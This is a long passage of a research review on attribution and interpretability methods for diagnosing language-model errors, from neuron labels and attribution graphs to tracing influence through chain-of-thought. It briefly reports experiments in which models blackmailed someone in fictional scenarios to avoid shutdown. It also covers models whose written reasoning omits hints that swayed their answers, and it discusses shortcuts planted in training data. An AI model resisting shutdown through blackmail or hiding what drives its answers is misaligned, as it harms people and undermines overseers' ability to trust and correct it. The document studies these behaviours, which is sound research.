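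This only works if somebody knows what the neuron usually fires on. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published descriptions of all of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model. According to Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who later used these descriptions in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron. A second model then tried to predict the neuron's activations from each candidate, and the candidate that gave the best predictions became the label. Choi and colleagues found the resulting descriptions similar in quality to a human expert's by automated measures.

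### Bible verses and the number 9.11

The descriptions came from Transluce, a research organisation that in October 2024 also released Monitor, an interface for inspecting the neurons behind an answer. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B stated that 9.8 is less than 9.11. Attribution pointed to neurons described as relating to September 11, gravity and Bible verses. When Transluce switched off the Bible-verse neurons, the model's accuracy at comparing numbers rose by 21 percentage points.

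The descriptions suggest a specific misconception. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and the date 9/11 comes after 9/8. A model that applied either ordering to decimals would treat the digits after the point as a whole number and put 9.11 above 9.8, because 11 is more than 8. The gravity neurons don't suggest such a rule. Gravitational acceleration near the Earth's surface is about 9.8 metres per second squared, which explains why 9.8 would activate these neurons but not why the model would get the comparison wrong.

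An input heatmap would probably have highlighted "9.11", unsurprisingly. The neuron descriptions added a guess about how the model interpreted the number.

The rise in accuracy is good evidence that the neurons contribute to the errors, but its size is hard to interpret without knowing which pairs the model compared. A model that picks the number with more digits after the point 70% of the time would score 30% on a test containing only pairs where that choice is wrong. Damage that made it choose at random would raise its accuracy to 50% without improving its arithmetic. Switching off the same number of neurons with similar scores but unrelated descriptions would help to rule this out. Testing pairs such as 9.8 and 9.91, where the false rule gives the right answer, would also help, because accuracy on these should stay high if the intervention removes only the misreading.

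### Rival explanations of the decimal error

Other accounts of the error don't involve the Bible. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to tokenization. Models often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", and compare the last tokens. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found signs that models represent numbers digit by digit rather than by size. They gave Llama 3 8B pairs of whole numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171, and the model was about as likely to fail when the numbers were far apart as when they were close.

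Both explanations can be true, since a separate token "11" may be what activates a neuron for verses. A counterfactual edit could help separate them. Asking whether 9.8 metres is longer than 9.11 metres makes a Bible reading much less natural but leaves both numbers' tokens unchanged. If the error persists, tokenization is the better explanation.

A model may also encode which number is larger but fail to use that information in its answer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested several small open models on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A probe of the models' internal states identified the larger number more than 90% of the time, while the models' answers were right only 50–70% of the time. This gap is consistent with an interfering association, though the result may not carry over to pairs of plain decimals.

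In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) found that the same error in the same model depended on the prompt's format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered incorrectly when the question was between "Q:" and "A:", but correctly when a plain version of the prompt ended in "Answer:". Both prompts contain the same numbers, so an association with the Bible can't be the whole explanation. If the association contributes, the format determines whether it takes effect.

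Sandoval then copied the output of the attention step in layer 10 from a successful run into a failing one, and the model answered correctly. The same copy at layer 9 or 11 did not fix the error. Copying the layer 10 output in the opposite direction produced the error. The fault may therefore lie partly in the information that reaches the place where the model makes the comparison.

Problems in the study limit what we can conclude from it. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but the model always picked its top token, so repeating one prompt adds almost nothing to a single run. The main text reports that the repair works on 80% of the number pairs, while the results show the error in two of five pairs and a repair in one. The appendix even lists the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the format that works.

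The five pairs are still interesting, because the suspected rule makes a prediction for each:

| Pair | Larger number if the decimals are read as whole numbers | Model's answer in the "Q:" and "A:" format |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.11 | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.12 | Right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.85 | Right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.25 | Right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.11 | Wrong |

The rule predicts five errors, but the model made two. Both involve a number ending in ".11", which might be a coincidence. Neither the verses nor the tokens explain why the model got the comparison with 8.12 right. The cue may be narrower than "decimals that look like verses", and testing this would take a few hundred pairs in several formats.

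Sandoval also tried to repair the error through eight neurons that were more active in the failing format, but this failed completely. This failure doesn't contradict the Monitor result, because a neuron can be more active without affecting the answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), of OpenAI, describe an earlier method that tested for such effects. Their team first selected the internal features that differed most between two versions of a model, then changed each feature's activation to measure its effect on the unwanted behaviour.

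### Building an attribution graph

A list of influential neurons doesn't show how they affect one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, addressed this with attribution graphs, which trace part of the path from prompt to answer. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Its neurons, like those of other language models, often respond to several unrelated things, so the team first replaced them with units that are easier to describe:

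1. They trained a second network to imitate the layers that contain the neurons, using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a single recognisable concept.
2. They ran a prompt through this replacement. Where its internal values differed from the original model's, they added an "error node" to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their size shows how much the explanation leaves out.
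3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the chosen output token. The features and these links form the graph. The calculation treats the attention patterns as fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one token over another.
4. They removed features and links that contributed little.
5. A researcher read texts that activate each remaining feature, gave it a short label and grouped features that seemed to do the same job.
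6. They suppressed or strengthened a group in the original model, and checked whether other groups and the answer changed as the graph predicted.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before running these tests, so they could not fit the labels to the results. But some of the agreement is automatic, because their procedure holds the earlier layers at fixed values, which guarantees that direct effects there match the graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They obtained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

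### When a familiar name leads to an invented answer

One of these cases concerns invented facts. When someone asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him. The graph showed "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

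The arrangement fails when the model recognises a name but can't supply the correct answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson.

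Jordan's and Karpathy's names both stop the model from declining to answer, but Jordan's also leads it to the answer, while Karpathy's leads it only to a field in which to guess. A heatmap would have trouble showing this difference because the name is the decisive part of both prompts and could score highly in each.

The interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features made the model name an apparently random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the Karpathy question eventually made it decline to answer. But activating the "unknown name" features did not make it decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

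The graph suggests that the model follows a false rule, roughly "if the name is familiar, answer". If so, it should also invent answers about other people it recognises but knows little about. The study includes only one naturally occurring error, so this prediction still needs testing. Asking the model the same question about each researcher in a list ranked by fame would be enough to start.

### A bracket that loses to "First"

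Attribution graphs can also be used without described features. Tan and colleagues used a simpler graph for failures that their heatmaps didn't seem to explain. In one failure, Qwen3-0.6B had to repeat a request word for word before answering it. The request was for two names for a tonic in double angular brackets. The model repeated the request correctly, but then wrote "First" instead of opening the brackets with "<<". The logit of "First" was 5.25 higher than that of "<<", which made "First" about 190 times as probable.

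In the heatmap, the word "First" in the prompt pushed strongly towards the error, while "<<" and "brackets" pushed strongly against it. Tan and colleagues saw no clear reason for the outcome because both sides had large scores. Their graph shows these contributions layer by layer. The two sides grew at similar rates until layer 16, where the score for "<<" jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook "First", partly because of earlier words, including "brackets such as". "<<" made further large contributions at layers 22 and 24, but "First" made them at layers 18, 20 and 23 and had contributed more by the end.

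Each point in this graph is the model's entire internal state for one token at one layer, without a description. The graph therefore shows where "First" won, which could help a researcher choose which layers to examine, but it doesn't show why "First" won.

The model may have written "First" because it was still copying the prompt. It had just copied the request, and the next sentence in the prompt was "First repeat the request above word for word". If so, changing that sentence to "Begin by repeating the request above" should make the model write "Begin". The high score for "First" in the heatmap is enough to suggest this test, so the heatmap may have been more useful here than Tan and colleagues allowed.

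### When the description is wrong

A description such as "Bible verses" is a hypothesis, and the usual ways of checking descriptions have weaknesses. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found that many common quality measures give the same score even after massive changes to the labels that define a concept. Some researchers ask people to compare a description with the texts that activate a neuron most. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that this doesn't show whether the description fits weaker activations, or whether other texts that match the description activate the neuron at all.

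The strongest activations can also mislead because a neuron may respond to something much earlier in the text or affect a word much later. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *ADAG* that, in Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. They automatically generated descriptions of groups of neurons from what activated each group and how it affected the output, then measured how well the descriptions predicted both. On questions about state capitals, the automatic descriptions predicted what activated a group about as well as human ones did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and predicted its effect on the output better (0.81 against 0.65). But the automatic description of what activated the "say Austin" group reached only 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the human one.

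A neuron's label can be far from its role, as the neurons behind the Dallas answer in Llama show. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores and manually selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. One that helped to produce "Austin" was described as "words ending in 'un'", and one in the Dallas group was mainly about Houston. Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way, but changing the "state" group did not, even though its label fits the question.

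Learned features don't necessarily avoid these problems. On a test of subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly with about 200 neurons, and needed at least as many learned features to do the same. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many features of one popular kind closely follow single neurons, and that the most active neurons are about as easy to interpret as the features.

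Repairs are also risky when a unit has several roles. In the bench model, switching off the neuron for "left" and "how many" corrects the answer to 8. If the same neuron handles real subtraction, switching it off will also make the model add when three of eight birds have left a branch. Someone who switched off the Bible-verse neurons would likewise need to check whether this caused other errors.

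A successful intervention shows that a unit affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the unit's label is correct. The repaired bench answer would be the same whether the neuron was labelled "what remains after a loss", "benches" or not labelled at all. Evidence for a label has to come from testing whether it predicts when the unit will be active. The Bible-verse neurons can be tested on software versions, because version 3.11 comes after version 3.8. If the neurons respond to version numbers as strongly as to scripture, "numbered items in order" would be a better description, and we would expect the same mistake in many prompts unrelated to the Bible.

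## Does attribution still work when the model reasons at length before answering?

Many current models write out their reasoning, sometimes for thousands of tokens, before they answer. Suppose a model responds to the bench question with "Three people left, so I subtract. 5 − 3 = 2. The answer is 2." To write the final "2", it only has to copy the result of its own subtraction. A heatmap for that token would highlight "= 2", and the word "left" in the prompt might have almost no colour.

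Attribution methods treat the model's written reasoning as more input. If they trace the answer back to the word "subtract" in that reasoning, they stop there, because the calculation doesn't cover why the model wrote "subtract".

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to measure the problem. They had Qwen3-8B find several items scattered through a long text, once answering directly and once reasoning first. It answered correctly both times. When it reasoned first, about 80% of the attribution went to the model's own words, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. The ranking of the prompt's words also got worse. The top-scoring tenth of the prompt included 26% of the words the model needed when it answered directly, but below 10% when it reasoned first, which is no better than picking a tenth of the words at random.

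### Direct and mediated influence

A prompt word can affect the answer along two paths:

- **Direct:** "left" in the prompt → "2" in the answer
- **Mediated:** "left" in the prompt → "so I subtract" in the reasoning → "2" in the answer

To separate them, a researcher can delete "left" and either keep the old reasoning or let the model write new reasoning. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

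| Prompt | Reasoning | Chance of answering 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With "left" | Original | 99% |
| Without "left" | Original | 98% |
| Without "left" | Written anew | 5% |

The direct effect is 1 percentage point and the total effect is 94 points, so 93 points pass through the reasoning. A score for the final token reflects only the direct effect, so "Left" can score close to zero even if it caused the error.

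*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) uses the same division for AI agents. It measures the direct effect of an action by changing that action while keeping all later actions as they originally were, and counts the rest of the total effect as mediated. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) compares the direct and mediated effects to judge whether a model relies more on the problem or on its written reasoning.

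### Explaining the first wrong token

One way to avoid this difficulty is to explain the token where the reasoning first goes wrong. In the bench response, that token is somewhere in "left, so I subtract", before the model has a wrong result to copy. Tan and colleagues used this approach, and most of their labels stayed the same when they let the model reason first.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* that first errors tend to occur in similar places, which makes the approach more useful for diagnosis. They gave four open models seven tasks that can be made longer without requiring any new skill, such as multiplying longer numbers. For each task they defined roughly five to ten types of error, and one or two types usually accounted for most failures. One task, parity, asks whether something happened an odd or even number of times. When it involved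 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling a wrong name.

As the tasks got longer, these main error types increased while the others changed little. Part of the increase may be due to the number of steps, since errors that can occur at every step become more common in longer tasks even if the model gets no worse at any single step. For example, a model that recalls each name correctly 99% of the time will get through 10 recalls without a mistake in 90% of cases, but through 50 in only 61%. "Recalls a wrong name" also falls short of a misconception, because it describes where the model fails but doesn't predict which name it will write.

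Li and colleagues traced many of these errors to particular attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Switching off a single head often restored the right token. Automating this repair raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy by 6.8 points. When they gave the program the exact locations of the errors, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the wrong token.

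### Memorised word associations

Even after someone finds the wrong token, its cause may not be in the prompt. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced STIM, which compares a model's choices with word patterns in its training data. They used OLMo 2, a model whose training text is public and searchable.

STIM takes the 20 tokens the model considered most likely at a given point and checks whether their probabilities rise and fall with how often each one appears in the training text alongside certain other words. It does this for three sources:

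- **Local:** the words immediately before the token
- **Mid-range:** influential words earlier in the response
- **Long-range:** influential words in the prompt

The score is a rank correlation, so it equals 1 if the model ranks the 20 candidates exactly by frequency. In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list, and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". For "5", the local score was 0.81, the mid-range score was 0.24, and the long-range score was 0.03. The model seems to have continued "appearing" with a number that often follows it.

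To apply STIM to failures, the team used one model to find the first faulty step and GPT-4o to pick out the wrong tokens in it. Across four tasks, each in a familiar and an unusual version, the local source scored highest for 44–67% of the wrong tokens, with the 67% coming from ordinary word problems. The prompt scored highest for only 13–30%. If these figures reflect real causes, looking for a cue in the prompt would miss most of these errors.

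However, the scores are correlations, and one source always has the highest score, even if all three are low. Language models learn to give common continuations a high probability, so the local source may also have the highest score for many correct tokens. On the familiar versions of the tasks, correct steps had higher memorisation scores than incorrect ones, but the pattern reversed on the unusual versions, such as problems with numbers in base 2.

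The scores located errors better than chance. In faulty steps, the highest-scoring token was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a randomly chosen token. To test the explanation in the fruit example, a researcher could replace "appearing" with "the count is" and see whether the model still writes 5.

### Following the chain back to the prompt

Another approach is to explain each reasoning step and then link the explanations. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) does this with a method called CAGE. CAGE builds graphs that connect pieces of text, unlike the graphs of internal features discussed earlier.

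CAGE scores how much each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on every earlier sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the paths. If A is the table of direct scores, the table of total scores is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where A² covers paths with one step in between, A³ covers paths with two, and I is the identity matrix.

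Suppose the answer to the bench question gets 90% of its score from the sentence "so I subtract" and 10% directly from the prompt:

| Phrase | Direct share of the answer | Share of "so I subtract" | Total share of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.65 |
| "how many" | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.21 |
| "in total" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.14 |

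Direct scores alone would rank "left" last, but including the reasoning moves it to first. Across several models and datasets, CAGE improved the faithfulness scores of existing methods by up to 40% on average.

CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which is a serious drawback for diagnosing errors. In the earlier bench model, "in total" pushed against the wrong answer, and CAGE can't show that. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores would cancel out or change sign repeatedly along the paths. Multiplying along paths can also give credit to the wrong word. The sentence "Three people left, so I subtract" takes a number and an operation from different parts of the prompt. If a later step uses only the number, some of the credit still goes to "left".

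Explaining each token of a long response separately is slow. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, scores a whole stretch of text in one pass and then repeats the calculation for the reasoning words that mattered most. For a response of 5,000 tokens, it took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest alternative they tested. On tasks that involve tracking variables through a series of assignments, FlashTrace ranked 51–75% of the relevant words in the top tenth, compared with 17–23% for AttnLRP. But when the model had to look up eight items at once, both methods ranked only about 8% of the relevant words in the top tenth.

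Tracing an answer back through the intermediate steps seems to matter more than the choice of scoring method. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces the actions of AI agents back through long conversations. Explaining each intermediate turn in the same way as the final one raised the share of original sources it found on one benchmark from 18% to 87%. Even a simple scorer that measured only similarity of meaning improved from 39.8% to 76.5%. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the idea to models that reason about images. It reports results separately for right and wrong answers, which is important for diagnosis because a method that works well on correct answers may not work on errors.

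### Explaining the whole response

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that keeps the positive and negative signs. The method measures how much less likely the model's exact response, including its reasoning, becomes when a neutral token replaces the prompt words under study. It then divides the difference among those words. The prompt word "left" gets credit for making "so I subtract" more likely, because that phrase is part of the text being explained.

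Gradients describe only very small changes, so DeltaTrace replaces them with the slope between the two runs. If a unit inside the network has input a and output h, the slope is

(h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀),

where 1 marks the original run and 0 the run with masked words. Like AttnLRP, the method splits the joint effect of two multiplied quantities equally, so "left" and "how many" would again get 2 points each in the bench model. The scores add up to the measured difference.

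Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B by removing words in order of their scores and recording how quickly the response became less likely. DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks, including all those involving mathematics or combining facts. FlashTrace did better on the other three, where the model had to look up several items.

These scores show why the whole response was likely, not why it was wrong. In a long response, the contribution of "left" to one bad step may be small compared with the contributions of other words to hundreds of harmless steps. DeltaTrace can also explain a single step, but it then holds the earlier reasoning fixed, so the scores again omit any influence that passed through that reasoning.

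*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes AttriCoT, which treats each reasoning step separately. It applies leave-one-out to every part of the prompt and every reasoning step, and measures how the probability of each later step changes. This gives a score for every pair of an earlier part and a later step, while the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of parts. Because all the other steps stay in place, each score still measures a direct effect.

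### Letting the model continue differently

Resampling captures the mediated effects by having the model regenerate the rest of its reasoning. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues generated 100 new continuations from the point just before each sentence. They kept the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared their final answers with those from 100 continuations that included the original sentence.

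In a study of 20 responses by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to ten hard mathematics questions, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the final answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. A calculation may be necessary for the answer, but the model will usually do it anyway once it has settled on a plan.

A model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasoned that five base-16 digits with four binary digits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The chance of a correct final answer fell from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then jumped at the thirteenth, which set out a plan to convert the number to decimal first. Interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer immediately did not reveal the importance of this plan, because the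 model had not yet done the conversion.

The initial mistake may come from a misconception, the rule "multiply the number of base-16 digits by four". This rule gives the wrong answer when a number's first digit is between 1 and 7, and the right answer when it is 8 or higher. Testing a few dozen such numbers would show whether the model makes the error regularly.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured direct effects by blocking the model's attention to one sentence at a time. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average, 0.34 for sentences close together). Some of the difference is random noise, but some is expected because resampling also measures indirect effects.

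The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The average response had 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations for each sentence would mean more than 14,000 partial responses. Removing a sentence may also have little effect if the model writes the same idea again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly until the idea no longer reappears. They also found that handwritten sentences inserted into the reasoning affected a model's decisions much less than sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point, so when an edit appears to do nothing, the model may simply be ignoring it.

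The equivalent test for a prompt word is to delete it and have the model reason from the start many times. This takes far fewer runs than testing every sentence, but the researcher has to choose which word to delete.

### Recognising faulty steps from inside

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for signs of error in the internal computation of Llama 3.1 8B. They built an attribution graph of internal features for each reasoning step and summarised it with statistics, such as how many features were active and how strongly they influenced the output. They then trained a classifier on these statistics to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

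The table shows the classifier's scores on Boolean logic, arithmetic and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each score is the probability, in per cent, that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Training data | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
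| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best competing method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The classifier beat the competing methods when it was trained on the task it was tested on, but did poorly on most tasks it had not seen. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways internally. But the tasks also differ in wording and format, which could change the graphs even if the errors were alike.

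A score of 92.5 doesn't mean that 92.5% of the judgements are correct. To catch 95% of the errors, the classifier would also flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K. Since most steps are correct, most of the flags would be false alarms.

The graphs were more informative in one case. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model calculated 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. This suggests that the model follows a rule such as "multiply as soon as possible", but the researchers would need to test this on many more expressions. The model also had no specialised training in long reasoning, so the method may work differently on models that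 often backtrack.

### Why not just read the reasoning?

Attribution can still be useful when a model writes out its reasoning, such as "Three people left, so I subtract", because models often leave out what influenced them. Researchers test for this by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. The test goes back to work by Turpin and colleagues in 2023.

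Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test with three small models and three kinds of hint: a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours some answer, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and black squares marking an option. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning omitted it in at least 80% of cases. For two larger models, one of them a reasoning model, the figure was as low as 65% on one dataset. These figures are uncertain because the language model used to detect mentions often made mistakes.

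Newer work suggests the same. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) notes that reasoning models seem to mention such hints more often than other models, but still far from always. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) puts the hint into the reasoning itself and concludes that the reasoning affects the output but models don't acknowledge it.

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling such reasoning unfaithful, since any short account has to leave something out. When they sampled one model 16 times with the professor hint, it mentioned the hint at least once in nearly 90% of cases. Extra samples barely helped with the other two hints in the small models. But whether the reasoning is unfaithful or just incomplete matters little for diagnosing an error, because a reader can't see the cue either way.

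They also measured how the hints worked. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt x and reasoning c, and let x′ and c′ be the versions with the hint. Then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

mediated effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

The metadata hint influenced the answer mainly directly, while the black squares influenced it mainly through the reasoning, even though the reasoning contained no mention of them. A heatmap for the answer token would therefore be more likely to show the metadata than the squares.

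Stated reasons can also have little effect. Macar and colleagues studied fictional scenarios in which models blackmailed someone to avoid being shut down. Removing sentences that seem to explain the decision, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", made almost no difference to it.

In another experiment, the researchers took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a professor hint it never mentioned. They copied the first few sentences into a prompt without the hint, let the model finish, and repeated this with more and more sentences. Across 40 questions, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences, with no single sentence responsible for most of the change. The model also wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less often when it had the hint.

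Errors like these may have no first wrong token to explain, because each sentence can be reasonable on its own and still slightly favor the hinted answer. A researcher who suspects the hint can measure its full effect by deleting it and letting the model reason again from the start.

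## How often are the scores right when the true cause is known?

The true cause of an ordinary error is unknown, so researchers have no correct heatmap to check an attribution method's heatmap against. Instead, they build a model or task in which the answer has to depend on a cue they have chosen, confirm that it does, and check whether the method ranks that cue first.

For example, someone could train a model on problems where the made-up word "zorp" always means the answer is the difference between the two numbers. If the model then subtracts whenever "zorp" appears, and nothing else in the problem could tell it to subtract, a faithful heatmap should give "zorp" the highest score.

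### Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested attribution in this way on models that classify film reviews and online comments:

1. They copied some of the texts, inserted made-up tokens and set the labels of these copies according to the tokens. This made the training data 20% larger.
2. They trained one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
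3. They tested both on new texts where the planted tokens determined the label. The first model was right at least 99.7% of the time. The second was right 50% of the time, so nothing else in the texts gave the label away.
4. They calculated precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted ones. If the shortcut had two tokens, they looked at the top two.

They planted three kinds of shortcut: a single token that decides the label, a token that decides it only when another particular token is present, and a pair of tokens whose order decides it. The table shows the precision for film reviews that average 20 tokens. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older kind of network that processes text word by word. LIME works much like ContextCite.

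| Method | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 99% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| Gradient average | 41% | 44% | 42% | 28% | 23% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 58% | 31% | 100% | 76% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 58% | 71% | 100% | 87% | 71% |
| LIME | 98% | 88% | 77% | 100% | 84% | 85% |

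No method was best in every case. Gradient times input found the single token every time in the LSTM but less than a third of the time in BERT. Its precision in the LSTM also fell to 35% for the token in context when the reviews were about ten times as long.

Small choices mattered as much as the method. The gradient norm and the gradient average summarize the same list of numbers for each token. If the list is 3, −3 and 1, its norm (its length as a vector) is about 4.4, while its average is only 0.33 because 3 and −3 cancel out. Bastings and colleagues think choices like this explain why another team had found planted single tokens only 12–13% of the time. For integrated gradients on BERT, changing the baseline from mask tokens to padding tokens lowered the precision for ordered pairs from 71% to 14%. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference.

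The gradient norm did best on BERT, but it has no sign. In the bench model with the target 4AB − C, it would show that "left" matters more than "in total", but not that their effects have opposite signs.

In another test, the planted token always contradicted the review's original label, so a human reader would call the model's answers wrong. This setup is closer to a misconception, and the results were very similar.

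### Making sure the model needs the cue

Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. If a watermark appears on every photograph of one bird species, a classifier can still recognise the bird and ignore the watermark. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in an earlier benchmark that paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds. A model could score highly using either the animals or the backgrounds alone, so a heatmap that highlighted the animal wasn't necessarily wrong.

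They solved this by replacing the photographs' labels with coin flips, which broke any link between the two. They then altered only the photographs given a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the image. A classifier that ignores the alteration will be right half the time on average. Its chance of getting 190 of 200 test photographs right is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰, so an accuracy above 95% shows that the model relies on the alteration.

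Of 100 models, 70 passed that threshold. Nearly all of the attribution in their heatmaps should have fallen inside the altered region, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, it received 69% of the attribution on average, while a random heatmap would have given it 40%.

The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a model can rely on either. Attribution may have the same problem with language models. For example, if a model subtracts because a question lacks the words "in total", a heatmap can't colour the missing words.

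Zhou and colleagues also gave random labels to beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The models classified the reviews with over 97% accuracy, which they could do only by using these articles. Attention weights were almost useless for finding this cue, because articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 10.3% of the attention on average across 11 training runs.

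They also tested models that select a few words and classify the review from those words alone. These models selected almost only articles. But when only the articles in one half of the review carried information, the models sometimes selected articles from the other half too. A user might then correctly conclude that articles matter but misidentify which ones.

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) looked for false positives, where a method highlights a feature that matters little to the model, by comparing pairs of models that relied on the same feature to different degrees. Some widely used methods were more likely than others to make this error.

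### One example that settles the rule

Current language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any training. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) used this in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* to write prompts that contain a known cause. In one task, "a a → a a a a" could mean "double the letters" or "add two letters". Most examples fit both rules, but "t t t → t t t t t" fits only the second. A model that answers "x →" with "x x x" should have relied on the "t t t" example and at least one of the others.

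The study used five tasks of this kind and a simpler one in which the model looked up a value from earlier in the prompt. For each task, the team created 360 questions and tested six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on the tasks and analysed only correct answers. For most methods, they explained the model's preference for the correct answer over the one the other rule would give.

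Erasing one example at a time worked best overall. Among the gradient methods, the gradient norm usually did best, and integrated gradients consistently did worst. Gradient methods tended to be less accurate on larger models. Asking the model which example had helped it most worked better on larger models, but worse when the prompt contained more examples. The gradient methods stayed as accurate or improved as the number of examples grew to 100.

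Even erasure often failed to rank the decisive example first among ten in Gemma-2-2B. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The table shows how often erasure succeeded and how often the model answered correctly without the decisive example, depending on which rule was correct.

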